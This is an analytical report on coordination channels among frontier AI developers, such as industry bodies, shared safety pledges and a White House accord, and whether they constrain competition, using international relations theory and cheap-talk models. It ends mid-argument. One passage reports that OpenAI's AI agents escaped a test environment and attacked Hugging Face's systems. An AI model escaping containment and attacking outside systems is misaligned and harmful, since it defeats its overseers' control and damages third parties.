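# Coordination channels among frontier AI developers and their effect on competitive conduct

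## The channels between frontier AI developers, and the question about them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. In late 2026 the main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose DeepMind laboratory builds the Gemini models; Meta; and xAI, which makes Grok and which Elon Musk has merged into his rocket company, SpaceX. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also train strong models and often sell them for less. The group has no clear boundary. Microsoft and Amazon build some models and also rent out other companies' models, and Nvidia, which mostly makes chips, has signed one of the same agreements.

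These companies compete hard but deal with each other constantly. In August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to a coding tool SpaceX had bought, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of use. By the end of the year, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, the two had signed a new deal with stronger protections, even though Musk had recently sued OpenAI for $150 billion and lost. This was ordinary trade between a supplier and a customer that are also rivals. The developers have also built coordination channels, meaning any standing or occasional means by which rivals exchange information, state intentions or agree on rules. Most of these channels concern safety. People disagree about whether they change how the companies compete, or only reflect how strong each company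 is and what it would have done anyway.

### What the developers compete on

Competitive conduct is whatever a developer does to get or stay ahead. Outsiders can look for evidence of five parts of it, though some leave much less evidence than others.

Research speed is the rate at which a developer produces more capable models. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes how developers have begun to shorten the gap between model generations by using AI systems to build better ones. David Robinson, a leader on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned in 2026, put that gap at "weeks" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026).

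Release dates are the easiest part to observe. Anthropic released its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 on October 7, 2026, nine days after the larger Sonnet 5.5. Also on October 7, OpenAI began rolling out a new ChatGPT interface for GPT-6, and Google's cloud business announced a workplace agent the next day. The International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* set these dates beside safety statements the companies' chief executives had made a few weeks earlier.

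Testing time is the period when a developer looks for faults and dangerous capabilities in a model before releasing it to the public. Safety pledges mostly focus on this period. It is hard to measure from outside because the public often can't check when testing began, and two companies can mean quite different things by "testing". An extra week of testing usually delays the release by a week.

Developers' prices are public and change often. Anthropic said that Haiku 5.5 costs about 75 percent less to run than the model it replaced. Some of the pressure on prices comes from abroad. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* reports that American customers, including Pinterest and Airbnb, are trying Chinese-built models partly because they cost less to run.

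Hiring is another channel. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, the legal scholar Felstead (2025) notes that developers are attracting researchers with growing pay packages, and cites a Bloomberg report that Meta hired an engineer away from Apple with an offer worth more than $200 million.

It helps to consider the five separately, because a channel can affect one without affecting the others. A developer that keeps a promise to test for longer can try to make up the lost weeks by hiring more people or starting on the next model sooner. An observer would have to track both testing time and research speed to see that the developer had shown restraint in the first while racing as hard as before in the second.

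### Five types of channel

The channels sort into five types.

- An industry body is a standing organisation that rivals pay for and take part in, such as the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members agreed in March 2025 to share information about certain dangers of their models.
- Shared commitments are promises that several developers make in the same words, such as those that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models.
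- Joint testing means that rivals examine each other's models or run common tests, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot that Felstead cites.
- Public statements between executives let one company announce an intention and others answer it in the open, as when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on September 12, 2026 calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk backed him the same day.
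- A government-convened accord is an agreement that officials bring the companies together to sign, such as the voluntary White House Accord of September 29, 2026, which six companies signed according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

In practice, the channels overlap. The Accord's signatories later agreed to coordinate their work through the Frontier Model Forum, as Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reported, so a government-convened accord now relies on an industry body. Private talks can also lie behind a public exchange. On September 15, three days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's policy chief Chris Lehane said that his company, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report. If Lehane's account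 is right, the talks began before the essay and were not prompted by it, although the order of the news reports could suggest otherwise.

### Communication, norms and representation

A channel can supply three separate things, and people who argue about "coordination" often have only one of them in mind.

Communication here means sharing facts and intentions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing* lists the categories that its members' agreement covers: weaknesses in models, threats from people who want to steal or tamper with them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. The list does not include release dates, research plans or prices. Rivals can therefore share a lot of useful information without discussing how fast they intend to develop AI.

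Shared norms are common standards of proper conduct. Developers can talk for years without forming any, and one developer can adopt another's practice without the two communicating. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were deliberately trying to create norms. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes a planned self-regulatory organisation modelled on the body that oversees American brokers and investment firms. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) cites people familiar with the plan who said the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A written standard becomes a norm only once engineers and managers treat it as the normal way to work.

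Representation concerns who takes part, on whose behalf, and with what authority to commit them. Most of the member-firm officials named in the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) run policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy. They can quickly relay a warning to their companies, but it is much less clear whether they can commit the research side to a later release date.

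The opposite case is a channel that includes very senior people but has no authority. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a 2026 statement asking the American government to back international tools for pacing, which means deliberately developing capabilities more slowly than a developer could, so that safety work can catch up. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They signed as individuals, though, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found disagreement in their published comments. One Google signatory thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to reacting in a panic.

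Some developers may also be left out of these channels. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the planned standards body, reported that its membership was undecided and that the planners did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of openly published models. Three companies could agree on a long testing period and then lose customers to a fourth that had not joined the discussions.

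### The constraint view and the reflection view

According to the constraint view, a channel makes developers act differently than they would have without it. This can be true even if developers do not comply perfectly and their aims stay the same. For example, a developer that fears its rival will rush might learn through a channel that the rival will wait, and therefore decide to wait too.

The case for expecting such effects starts with the race between developers. Felstead borrows a description of the race as a collective action problem, in which every developer would be better off if all of them took care, but each believes it is in its own interest to cut corners. The employees' statement expresses the same worry, that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. If that is the developers' real problem, a way to slow down together could solve it.

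The reflection view holds that a channel only mirrors the developers' relative capabilities and existing interests. Someone who holds it can accept that the developers meet often, sign sincerely and keep most of their promises, because in their view the developers wrote promises they already meant to keep, and the strongest members had the most say over the wording. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, came close to this view in September 2026. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), a Greek report on the three-company talks, he argued that the leaders' calls for stricter safety could preserve their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else.

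Neither view settles whether a channel is good. A channel that constrains developers might give them more time for safety work, or it might let them compete less and harm their customers. The Center for AI Safety notes that plaintiffs in the United States have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly. Those plaintiffs and the strongest supporters of pacing both assume that talk between rivals slows them down. If the reflection view is right, both groups are mistaken about how much the talk matters.

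### Why the same facts fit both views

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, sign a pledge to test every new model for six weeks before release. Each had already planned to do so before anyone proposed the pledge. An auditor confirms a year later that both complied, but this doesn't show that the pledge changed their conduct.

When a developer's conduct matches a rule, supporters of the constraint view can say that the rule shaped the conduct, while supporters of the reflection view can say that it described what the developer already planned to do. The effect of a channel is the difference between what a developer did and what it would have done without the channel. An auditor can measure only what the developer did, and better auditing would not help because the alternative never happened.

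The two views disagree only once circumstances change. Suppose a competitor outside the pledge releases a stronger model and customers start to leave. Without the pledge, Alder and Birch would each cut testing to three weeks. Keeping it means testing for three weeks longer, which is a long delay in an industry where new generations arrive weeks apart.

| Testing planned without the pledge | Reflection view predicts | Constraint view predicts |
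|---|---|---|
| Both planned six weeks | Six weeks each | Six weeks each |
| Both would now choose three weeks | Three weeks each, or a looser meaning of "testing" | More than three weeks, perhaps the full six |
| Alder planned six weeks, Birch three | Alder six, Birch three | Alder six, Birch more than three |

The two views predict the same conduct when the rule asks for what members already want, and different conduct when following it goes against their interests. As the last row shows, a single pledge can describe one member's plans and bind another's. For this reason, Gomez's complaint no longer fits neatly under the reflection view. If the leaders write down their own habits and smaller companies then have to follow them, the rule reflects what the leaders already do but constrains the rest, so the question has to be asked separately for each developer.

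The test is hard to run because real rules probably don't often ask for more than members want. Companies tend to sign rules they can accept, and a body can choose members who already comply. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* criteria require an applicant to show that it has safety reviews which may delay or suspend a release, so its members' caution is partly a result of selection. The Center for AI Safety judged that the White House Accord's commitments go little further than what the companies had already promised. In the plainest case of a shared interest, reported by City AM, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have used the Forum to share information about rivals who copy their models by training on the outputs, a practice known as distillation. All three lose money to copying, so we would expect them to cooperate under either view.

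A rule that is easy to follow can still be useful. Alder and Birch lost nothing by signing the pledge in the good year, and it might still keep them testing in the bad year, when they would lose trust by breaking a public promise. They would face that loss only because they signed, so if it keeps them testing, the pledge has constrained them. But this is a prediction about the bad year, and six weeks of testing in the good year is not evidence for it.

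Even evidence from the bad year can mislead. Suppose that Alder and Birch both test for longer than their commercial interest seems to recommend, but that an accident had frightened the whole industry the month before they signed. Each might have slowed down out of fear anyway, and the pledge might only reflect that fear. Something similar may have happened in 2026. In July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Holland & Knight report that OpenAI then paused some of its training and slowed its wider development. This was about two months before Amodei's essay and the exchange of support that followed. A developer can evidently slow down after a scare without any agreement with its rivals, so a count of slower releases that autumn would mix the effect of the scare with that of the developers'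 public statements.

A company can also weaken a rule by interpreting its wording loosely. Robinson complained that the Accord leaves the companies a lot of freedom, and a pledge to "test for six weeks" would too. Birch could comply by running a full programme of expert attacks on its model for six weeks, or by running an automatic check on the first day and waiting out the remaining time. The reflection view predicts that Birch will drift towards the second option as the disadvantages of waiting grow, without announcing that it has left the pledge.

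## What theories of diplomacy and institutions predict

Governments compete, sometimes to the point of war, but they also sign treaties, keep embassies in each other's capitals and fund organisations such as NATO. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether these arrangements change what governments do or only reflect who is powerful and what the powerful want. Both sides have developed detailed arguments, and many of them, though not all, also apply to AI developers.

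### The realist argument

Just after the Cold War, Western governments hoped that international institutions would keep the peace in Europe. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, argued that they were wrong. He defined an institution as a set of rules about how states should cooperate and compete. Governments negotiate the rules and often set up an organisation to look after them, but the organisation can't make anyone obey. If the definition is extended to companies, the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is also an institution.

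Mearsheimer is a realist in international relations, meaning that he explains what states do mainly by how much power each has. His argument starts from five assumptions: no authority stands above states, every state has some ability to hurt the others, no government can be certain what another intends, states want to survive, and they think strategically about how to survive, though often with poor information. None of these assumptions by itself makes states aggressive.

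A government may be right that its neighbour is friendly, but it can't be certain, and nobody will rescue it if it is wrong. So its safest course is to have more power than the neighbour, which helps whatever the neighbour's intentions are. The neighbour is in the same position and does the same. Copeland (2003), in *A Realist critique of the English School*, stresses that leaders who trust another state today still have to worry about a revolution there, a new leader, or a change in its intentions as its power grows.

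Governments find it hard to cooperate for two reasons. They worry that a partner will cheat, and they worry about relative gains, meaning how much they get out of a deal compared with the other side. Suppose Alder and Birch, the two invented developers that signed a six-week testing pledge, could also share reports of attempted break-ins, which would save Alder $10 million a year and Birch $30 million. If each company looks only at its own savings, they will share. But if Alder is worried about falling behind Birch, it may turn down the $10 million, because Birch could spend its extra $20 million on computing power. Alder could have this concern even if Birch were completely honest.

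Mearsheimer accepts that states sometimes cooperate. They form alliances against common enemies, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements while preparing for war with each other. He argues that such deals last when they roughly match the distribution of power and the parties have some protection against cheating. He concludes that institutions largely mirror the distribution of power, because the strongest states write the rules to keep or increase their share of it.

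His main example is NATO. He accepts that the alliance helped to prevent a third world war, but he credits the balance of power between the two superpowers and describes NATO as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat. A realist would similarly expect the strongest companies to write the planned AI standards body's rules to protect their own lead, and to stop following those rules once they no longer protected it. Aidan Gomez complained that the leaders wanted to set the rules for everyone else, which is close to a realist prediction.

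### How rules can help selfish parties

Mearsheimer's main opponents, the liberal institutionalists, agree with him that governments are selfish and that nobody can force them to keep their promises. But they think rules can get selfish governments to cooperate by changing what they know and what is in their interest. Institutions that work this way, without changing what the parties want, are thin institutions.

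Most of the theory is about cheating. Its supporters usually describe cheating with the prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. The dilemma is a two-player version of the collective action problem that Felstead sees in the AI race. Mearsheimer's summary of the theory lists four ways rules can help.

- Repetition: rules bring the same parties back to deal with each other again. If Birch secretly cuts its testing to three weeks, Alder can do the same with its next model, and Birch loses the benefits of a longer arrangement. Reciprocity of this kind also lets a company build a reputation for keeping its word, which makes others more willing to deal with it.
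- Linkage: rules can tie one subject to another. Alder might stop warning Birch about attempted thefts if Birch breaks the testing pledge.
- Monitoring: an auditor makes it more likely that a cheat will be caught. Mearsheimer thinks that the early warning matters more, because it lets the victim protect itself before the damage is serious.
- Lower transaction costs: standing arrangements save the parties from negotiating and checking every deal from scratch, so they can make more deals.

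All four work badly if one act of cheating can settle the contest, because a threat to retaliate later does not deter someone who expects no later round. This is why many scholars expected thin institutions to do better in trade than in military matters, where a betrayal can mean a quick and total defeat. AI development could resemble either. If a developer that cheats gains a few weeks of sales, its rivals can respond with their next models. If it uses those weeks to build AI systems that speed up its own research, its rivals might never catch up, and the threat of retaliation would do little to deter it.

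### What Keohane and Martin answered

Mearsheimer's main objection to the liberal institutionalists was that they addressed cheating but overlooked relative gains. He cited three studies of rich democracies dealing with each other. Stephen Krasner found that states negotiating over international communications hardly worried about cheating but cared a lot about who gained more. Joseph Grieco reached a similar conclusion about trade barriers between America and Europe, as did Michael Mastanduno about American policy towards Japan on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. These countries were allies, so fear of war can't easily explain the pattern. Mearsheimer mentions two other explanations, that governments may want their own firms to beat foreign ones for the sake of prosperity and that people like to compare themselves with others. Neither depends on a military threat,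 and both seem at least as likely to apply to companies as to states.

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, replied that relative gains matter more in some situations than in others. They cited work by Duncan Snidal showing that relative gains have little effect when cooperation brings large benefits or when more than two states are involved. For example, if one developer, Alder, refuses to help another, Birch, for fear that Birch will gain more, both may lose ground to three other developers that help each other. There are at least five American frontier developers and several Chinese ones, so by this argument relative gains should be a smaller obstacle to cooperation than in the Cold War. They could become a large obstacle again if two developers pulled far ahead of the rest.

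Keohane and Martin also argued that disputes over who gains more can make institutions more useful. Suppose Alder wants a common rule of eight weeks' testing and Birch wants four, but each would rather follow the other's rule than have none. Neither would gain by cheating once they had agreed, but they might argue over which rule to choose for so long that they end up with none. A standards body can help just by publishing a number that everyone expects everyone else to follow, which game theorists call a focal point. It can also publish information about who is benefiting, as members of an alliance disclose their military spending, so that no member has to assume the worst about the others' gains.

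Keohane and Martin then pointed to Mearsheimer's 1990 forecasts. He had written that without the Soviet threat the United States was likely to abandon Europe and NATO might fall apart, and he had expected the European Community to weaken. Five years later, NATO and the Community were both taking in new members. Keohane and Martin also asked why governments would spend money and reputation on organisations that had no effect. Mearsheimer answered that American policymakers disliked realism and had persuaded themselves to believe in institutions, which is hard to reconcile with his assumption that states act rationally.

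The same argument is weaker for AI developers. Membership of an industry body is cheap for companies of this size, and it could bring them good publicity or lighter regulation. Keohane and Martin concede a similar point when they suggest that an institution might pacify an inattentive public. We can infer from a company's spending on a channel that it expects some benefit, but the benefit need not be restraint by its rivals.

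Keohane and Martin had better evidence in Martin's study of the 1982 Falklands War. After Argentina seized the islands, Britain wanted other countries to impose economic sanctions. Its partners in the European Community did, and Martin found that the Community's rules had allowed a bargain linking the sanctions to members' budget contributions. Outside the Community, Britain got significant support only from Commonwealth countries and the United States, and the American support came after the fighting had started. Mearsheimer thought the case gave institutionalist theory little support because cheating was not the issue. Keohane and Martin answered that the Community's main effect was to link two subjects that would otherwise have stayed separate. This is a fairly convincing example of a channel making a deal possible, although Britain's European partners were also its neighbours and might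 have helped anyway.

Mearsheimer had written that institutions have no independent effect on state behaviour. Keohane and Martin replied that they do, meaning that whether an institution exists still matters when power and interests are held constant, and that its effect is larger in some conditions than in others. They said they did not believe institutions work regardless of power.

In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), the realist Kenneth Waltz took the institutionalists' statement that institutions matter in conjunction with power as a concession that their theory had become part of realism. A realist has little reason to object to a theory in which power and interests decide when an institution works.

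Waltz has a point about which school deserves credit for the theory, but that matters little to someone who wants to know whether a pledge leads to safer models. Suppose a channel adds one week of testing, and only while the leading developers are nervous. Waltz could call this a small effect that depends on power, and Keohane and Martin could call it an institutional effect, but they would agree that the channel added a week. Mearsheimer makes two different claims in the same passage, that institutions have no independent effect and that they matter on the margins. If the second is right, the constraint view is true to a small extent, and the remaining disagreement is about the size of the effect.

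### Thin and thick institutions

So far, what Alder and Birch want has not changed. Some scholars think that institutions can also change what their members want or what they consider proper conduct, and institutions that do this are called thick institutions.

Peter Hall and Rosemary Taylor's *Political Science and the Three New Institutionalisms* (1996) distinguishes a "calculus" approach to institutions from a "cultural" one. In the calculus approach, people follow a rule because they expect to do better by following it, given what others will do. In the cultural approach, institutions also supply the categories people think with, so some options never occur to them. James March and Johan Olsen's *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders* (1998) makes a similar distinction between a logic of consequences and a logic of appropriateness. A manager at Birch who follows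 the logic of consequences asks how an early release would harm the company, while one who follows the logic of appropriateness asks what a responsible developer does with a model that hasn't finished testing, and may never work out the harm to the company.

A thick institution gives people roles, such as a head of safety whose job is to say no to a release, and norms for how to act in them. New members learn both through socialisation. They copy others, are corrected when they get it wrong, and eventually stop thinking of what they do as a choice. March and Olsen suggest that one kind of institution can turn into the other. Alder and Birch might begin testing for six weeks because each fears the other's response. Ten years later, there may be nobody at either company who remembers why the period is six weeks or would feel comfortable with three.

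Thin and thick institutions can look identical from outside for a long time, but the companies in them should behave differently once the penalties disappear. If the auditor closes down and no replacement is planned, companies that complied for fear of getting caught no longer have a reason to comply, while companies in which testing has become normal should keep testing for a while, at least until they hire new managers or face heavy losses.

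Other authors use "thin" and "thick" differently. Some call a set of rules thick when it is detailed, formal or covers many subjects. Copeland describes states at one end of a scale as thickly immersed in shared norms and values, which refers to both how many norms they share and how deeply they hold them. In the sense taken from Hall and Taylor and from March and Olsen, the number of rules is irrelevant. A hundred-page agreement is thin if its members follow it only to avoid penalties, and an unwritten habit can be thick. Tim Dunne's *New thinking on international society* (2001) draws a related distinction between rules that only regulate how states deal with each other and a deeper society whose members share values about what they should try to achieve. Dunne's distinction is still slightly different, because two developers could both regard long testing as the only decent way to behave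 while disagreeing about what AI is for.

### Diplomacy as an institution

The central question in this debate is whether diplomacy does more than "oil the wheels" between states, and whether it can achieve anything that power alone can't. The English historian Herbert Butterfield asked this in a note quoted in Sharp's *Herbert Butterfield, the English School and the civilizing virtues of diplomacy* (2003). In the late 1950s he helped set up a committee of scholars to study such questions, and the tradition that grew out of it became known as the English School.

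Its best-known member, Hedley Bull, argued in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that states can form a society without a government above them. They do so when they are conscious of some common interests and values, consider themselves bound by common rules and take part in common institutions. By institutions Bull meant long-standing practices more than organisations, and he listed five: diplomacy, international law, the balance of power, the great powers and war. Kerr (2018), in *Bull, Hedley (1932-1985)*, gives Bull's definition of diplomacy as the peaceful conduct of relations, through official agents, between states "and other entities with standing in world politics". Bull thought that diplomats communicate, negotiate, gather information, reduce friction and symbolise the society to which their states belong.

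Scholars disagree about whether Bull thought that diplomacy constitutes international society, which could not exist without it, or only reflects a society that exists for other reasons. Iver Neumann argued in 2003 that Bull treated all five of his institutions as reflective. *Is Hedley Bull's Institution of Diplomacy Constitutive or Reflective of International Society?*, a 2013 student essay by Abigail Temperley on E-International Relations, argues instead that most of Bull's five functions of diplomacy are essential to international society. For example, Bull expected encounters between communities to be brief and hostile without negotiation, and negotiators at the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 established the principle that states should stay out of each other's internal affairs. The essay concedes that the symbolic function is harder to fit into this argument, since a symbol reflects what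 it stands for, and that Bull said diplomacy depends on rules which states have already accepted.

Temperley is probably right that Bull thought a society of states needs diplomacy, but this gives little support to the constraint view. A telephone call requires a line, yet the line has little influence on what the callers decide. Similarly, developers could need some channel to have any common standards, even though each particular meeting changed nothing.

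The word "reflect" can also mislead, because Neumann means that diplomacy reflects the shared rules of international society, while Mearsheimer means that institutions mirror power. A safety forum could easily reflect shared rules in Neumann's sense even if its members had picked up those norms elsewhere, for instance from the universities where their researchers trained. The norms, rather than the forum, would then constrain the members, and the forum would be one of the places where outsiders could see those norms.

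Some critics think the English School is just a more polite version of realism, and Sharp admits that Butterfield's essays give this view some support. Butterfield wrote as if the balance of power were close to a law requiring states to restrain themselves and join together against any state that does not. But he also thought the balance was an idea that rulers and their advisers had to invent, and that it worked only as long as people stayed loyal to it. Before the eighteenth century, he could find only some clever moves that looked like it to a modern reader. If he was right, even the mechanism realists rely on most needs some shared understanding to work.

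Later writers tried to describe what diplomats do. *The English School on Diplomacy* (2006) recommends studying diplomacy as a concrete practice that people carry out within changing norms and organisations. Christer Jönsson and Martin Hall take a similar approach in *Essence of Diplomacy* (2005), which divides diplomacy into three dimensions: communication, representation and the reproduction of international society.

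Diplomats communicate through late replies, junior delegates and unreturned calls as well as through what they say. Many messages between AI developers are cheap talk, meaning that the sender gives up nothing by sending them and they bind nobody, so a rival has to decide how seriously to take them.

Jönsson and Hall divide representation into "acting for" others and "standing for" them. A diplomat acts for a government when carrying out its instructions, and the important questions are how much freedom the instructions allow and whether the government will honour the result. A diplomat stands for a government when other people treat the diplomat's presence and behaviour as the government's own. A person can do one without the other. A policy official who attends the Frontier Model Forum can act for a company on the matters in their brief, but few outsiders would recognise them. A chief executive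 on a conference stage stands for the company whether or not the board has agreed to anything. The employees who signed the 2026 pacing statement had no authority to act for their employers, although many readers must have taken their signatures as a sign of what the companies thought. Jönsson and Hall's distinction suggests that a chief executive who stands for a company can matter too, by creating expectations that are embarrassing to disappoint, whereas a realist would say that only the people who control the company's money and computers matter.

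The third dimension, reproduction, concerns how a society continues as its members change. Existing members decide whom to recognise as a member, and newcomers learn how members behave. This matters in AI because the group of frontier developers has changed quickly and will probably change again. An industry body that admits a new company has to decide what membership requires, and the company has to decide whether membership is worth meeting those requirements.

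### Copeland's criticism

Copeland argues that the English School has never shown that shared norms lead states to cooperate. Testing that claim requires measuring the norms separately from the cooperation. Bull thought the proper way was to find out what leaders believed. In practice, Copeland says, most English School authors looked at how many agreements states signed, which institutions they joined and how warmly their diplomats spoke about working together. Those are forms of cooperation. With these measures, norms will seem to strengthen whenever cooperation rises and weaken whenever it falls, so no evidence could count against the theory.

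An analyst could easily make the same mistake with AI developers by counting the companies that have published safety frameworks, treating a high count as proof of a shared safety norm, and then using that norm to explain why the companies published them. This reasoning is circular because the frameworks are the only evidence for the norm that is supposed to explain them. The companies might instead have published them to satisfy customers, regulators or their lawyers.

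Copeland also argues that English School authors rarely say how norms work, whether by giving states information, changing their interests or altering their beliefs about each other. He doubts their account of history as well. Bull and Adam Watson thought that the society of states built by the European powers was most universal before 1945, but that period included two world wars. Copeland attributes the superpowers' greater cooperation in the 1970s to fear of nuclear destruction rather than to a new regard for norms.

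Copeland says he would change his mind if scholars could show from documents that leaders understood a norm and followed it even though power and security pushed them the other way. He doesn't think China's entry into international organisations after 1970 is enough, because China may have absorbed the norms but also wanted trade and foreign technology. He doubts that anyone will find many cases of great powers giving up power for the sake of a norm.

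One way supporters of the English School can answer Copeland is to do the documentary research he asks for. He says that American constructivists, who share the School's interest in norms, have done much better with documents. For AI developers, the equivalent documents would be the minutes of a release decision or the messages in which managers argued about a deadline. These are mostly private, but lawsuits and departing employees sometimes make them public.

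Researchers can also look at what happens when someone breaks a norm. If a developer releases a model early and its rivals say nothing, the norm was probably weak or absent. If rivals protest, its own staff complain and the company offers excuses, people evidently think a standard exists, even though the company broke it. This measure does not use cooperation as evidence, but a company can easily offer excuses to the press without anyone inside feeling guilty.

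A more philosophical answer is that norms define what states are and what their actions mean, much as the rules of chess define checkmate, so it's a mistake to treat norms as a cause that makes some behaviour more or less common. Copeland expects some resistance of this kind and replies that anyone who wants to explain why states cooperate needs to say what causes it. He is surely right when the choice is between the constraint view and the reflection view, because both are claims about what the companies would have done otherwise.

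### Where the comparison with companies breaks down

These theories are about states, so applying them to companies takes some argument. In *Diplomatic Theory of International Relations* (2008), Sharp argues that diplomacy is not limited to sovereign states. He bases it on the fact that people live in groups, and that they feel less committed to outsiders than to each other and are more likely to misunderstand them. This is true of companies too, though other parts of the theory fit them less well.

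The largest difference between companies and states is that companies can take each other to court. Realists assume that there is no authority above states, but American companies are subject to the law. If one breaks an ordinary contract with another, a judge can order it to pay. When OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on stronger protections for their supply deal, each could expect the law to help enforce them. Most safety pledges are not contracts of this kind, so companies that make them are in a position closer to that of states. The law can also obstruct cooperation. Two governments can agree to build fewer missiles, but two companies that agree to develop products more slowly may be breaking competition law.

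Regulators can give companies a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on trusting each other. A government can turn a voluntary rule into a legal one, punish a company that ignores it, or threaten to do so if the industry doesn't act. A pledge may therefore look like a successful institution when companies keep it because a regulator is watching, or signed it to persuade the regulator not to intervene.

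Failure is also less terrible for a company than for a state. Mearsheimer says that states do not compete as if in an economic marketplace, because political competition can end in mass killing. A company that loses can sell itself to a rival, and its employees can find other jobs. Its managers may still behave as though survival were at stake, particularly if they believe that whoever builds the most powerful AI will keep the lead permanently. But Mearsheimer's argument depends on real danger, and most commercial competition involves less of it.

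Companies can also own parts of each other, which states generally can't. Google competes with Anthropic and has invested in it, so it gains something when Anthropic does well. An outside investor with shares in several developers likewise gains when any of them does well, and might prefer that they all test for longer or that they all raise their prices. Shared ownership should weaken the worry about relative gains, and rivals might restrain themselves even without a coordination channel.

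Staff often move between AI companies. A researcher who changes companies brings habits, friendships and a good idea of how long the former employer really tests its models. These moves make it easier for companies to monitor each other and could spread norms faster than any forum. They also make the effect of forums harder to study, since two companies may come to behave alike because they have employed the same people.

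These differences apply mostly to companies in the same country. An American and a Chinese developer have no common regulator, and a court order in one country may be hard to enforce in the other. Their governments also worry about military power, so a commercial lead can become a matter of national security. The realist argument should apply better to channels between the two countries than to an agreement between two companies in San Francisco.

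### What each theory predicts

The table applies the theories to three events that could happen to any group of developers with shared safety rules. None of the scholars above wrote about AI companies, so the predictions are inferences from their arguments. The row on thick institutions assumes that the norms have had time to take hold, which may not yet be true in such a young industry.

| Theory | A member gains a large lead | Compliance becomes costly | A newcomer arrives |
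|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | The leader rewrites the rules to suit itself or ignores them. The others follow if they must, or join forces against it. | Members cut back to what they would have done anyway, openly or by reading the rules loosely. | A strong newcomer gets a say in the rules. The others ignore a weak one or try to hold it back. |
| Thin institutions | The leader keeps to the rules while it still needs something from the others, such as warnings or trust. Disputes over who gains become sharper. | Members comply until the cost is greater than the expected penalty, including lost reputation and retaliation. Better monitoring keeps them compliant for longer. | Members admit the newcomer if it has something to offer and accepts monitoring. If it stays out and takes their customers, they loosen the rules. |
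| Thick institutions | The leader keeps its old routines for some time and feels that it should justify any exception. | Members go on complying after it has stopped paying, and staff object to shortcuts. If costs stay high, the norm wears away slowly. | Members teach the newcomer how to behave. It begins to follow the rules even where nobody checks. |

The middle column is the most useful for telling the theories apart, though realism and thin institutions are more similar than they appear. Both predict that a selfish company will keep a rule only while doing so benefits it. They differ on whether the channel itself has added an incentive, such as a penalty Birch would not otherwise face. If Birch keeps testing for six weeks only because customers have always punished careless companies, a realist can explain its behaviour without mentioning the pledge.

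A newcomer's treatment is hard to interpret because each theory can explain it differently. If a standards body excludes a competitor, a realist will say that the members are protecting their position, and a liberal institutionalist will say that the competitor refused to accept monitoring. Someone who believes in thick institutions may say that the competitor had not yet learned to behave like a member. A newcomer's good conduct after joining may also be a selection effect, since bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum admit companies that are already careful about safety. It would be more informative to study how a company that joined with poor safety practices behaves in areas that the rules do not cover.

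## What formal models of an AI race say communication can change

Liberal institutionalists think a channel can change what selfish rivals know and which choices benefit them. Game theorists can check whether that reasoning is consistent by listing each developer's options and assigning a number to every outcome. Nobody has measured the actual values, so such a model can show what a channel could do under stated conditions, but not which conditions the developers face.

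### When words that cost nothing carry information

*Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) defines cheap talk as communication in which the sender's and receiver's payoffs depend on the facts and on what the receiver does, but not directly on the message.

Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such talk can be worth something, because listeners act on what they hear, and a speaker who shares the listener's interests is worse off if the listener acts on a lie. In their example, a firm wants to put able applicants in a demanding job and less able ones in an easier job. If each applicant would also be happier in the job that suits her, she will tell the truth about her ability and the firm can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that everyone wants it, everyone will claim to be able and the firm will learn nothing.

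Most dealings between rivals fall between these cases, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed this middle ground in 1982. Suppose Alder has found a dangerous fault that Birch's next model probably shares. Alder knows how many weeks Birch needs to look for it, but Birch knows only that the number is from 0 to 12. Birch wants to spend exactly as long as it needs. Alder also wants Birch's model to be safe, but would like Birch to spend one extra week, to slow its rival down. Alder can't credibly name a number, because Birch would subtract a week from it, Alder would add a week to compensate, and so on.

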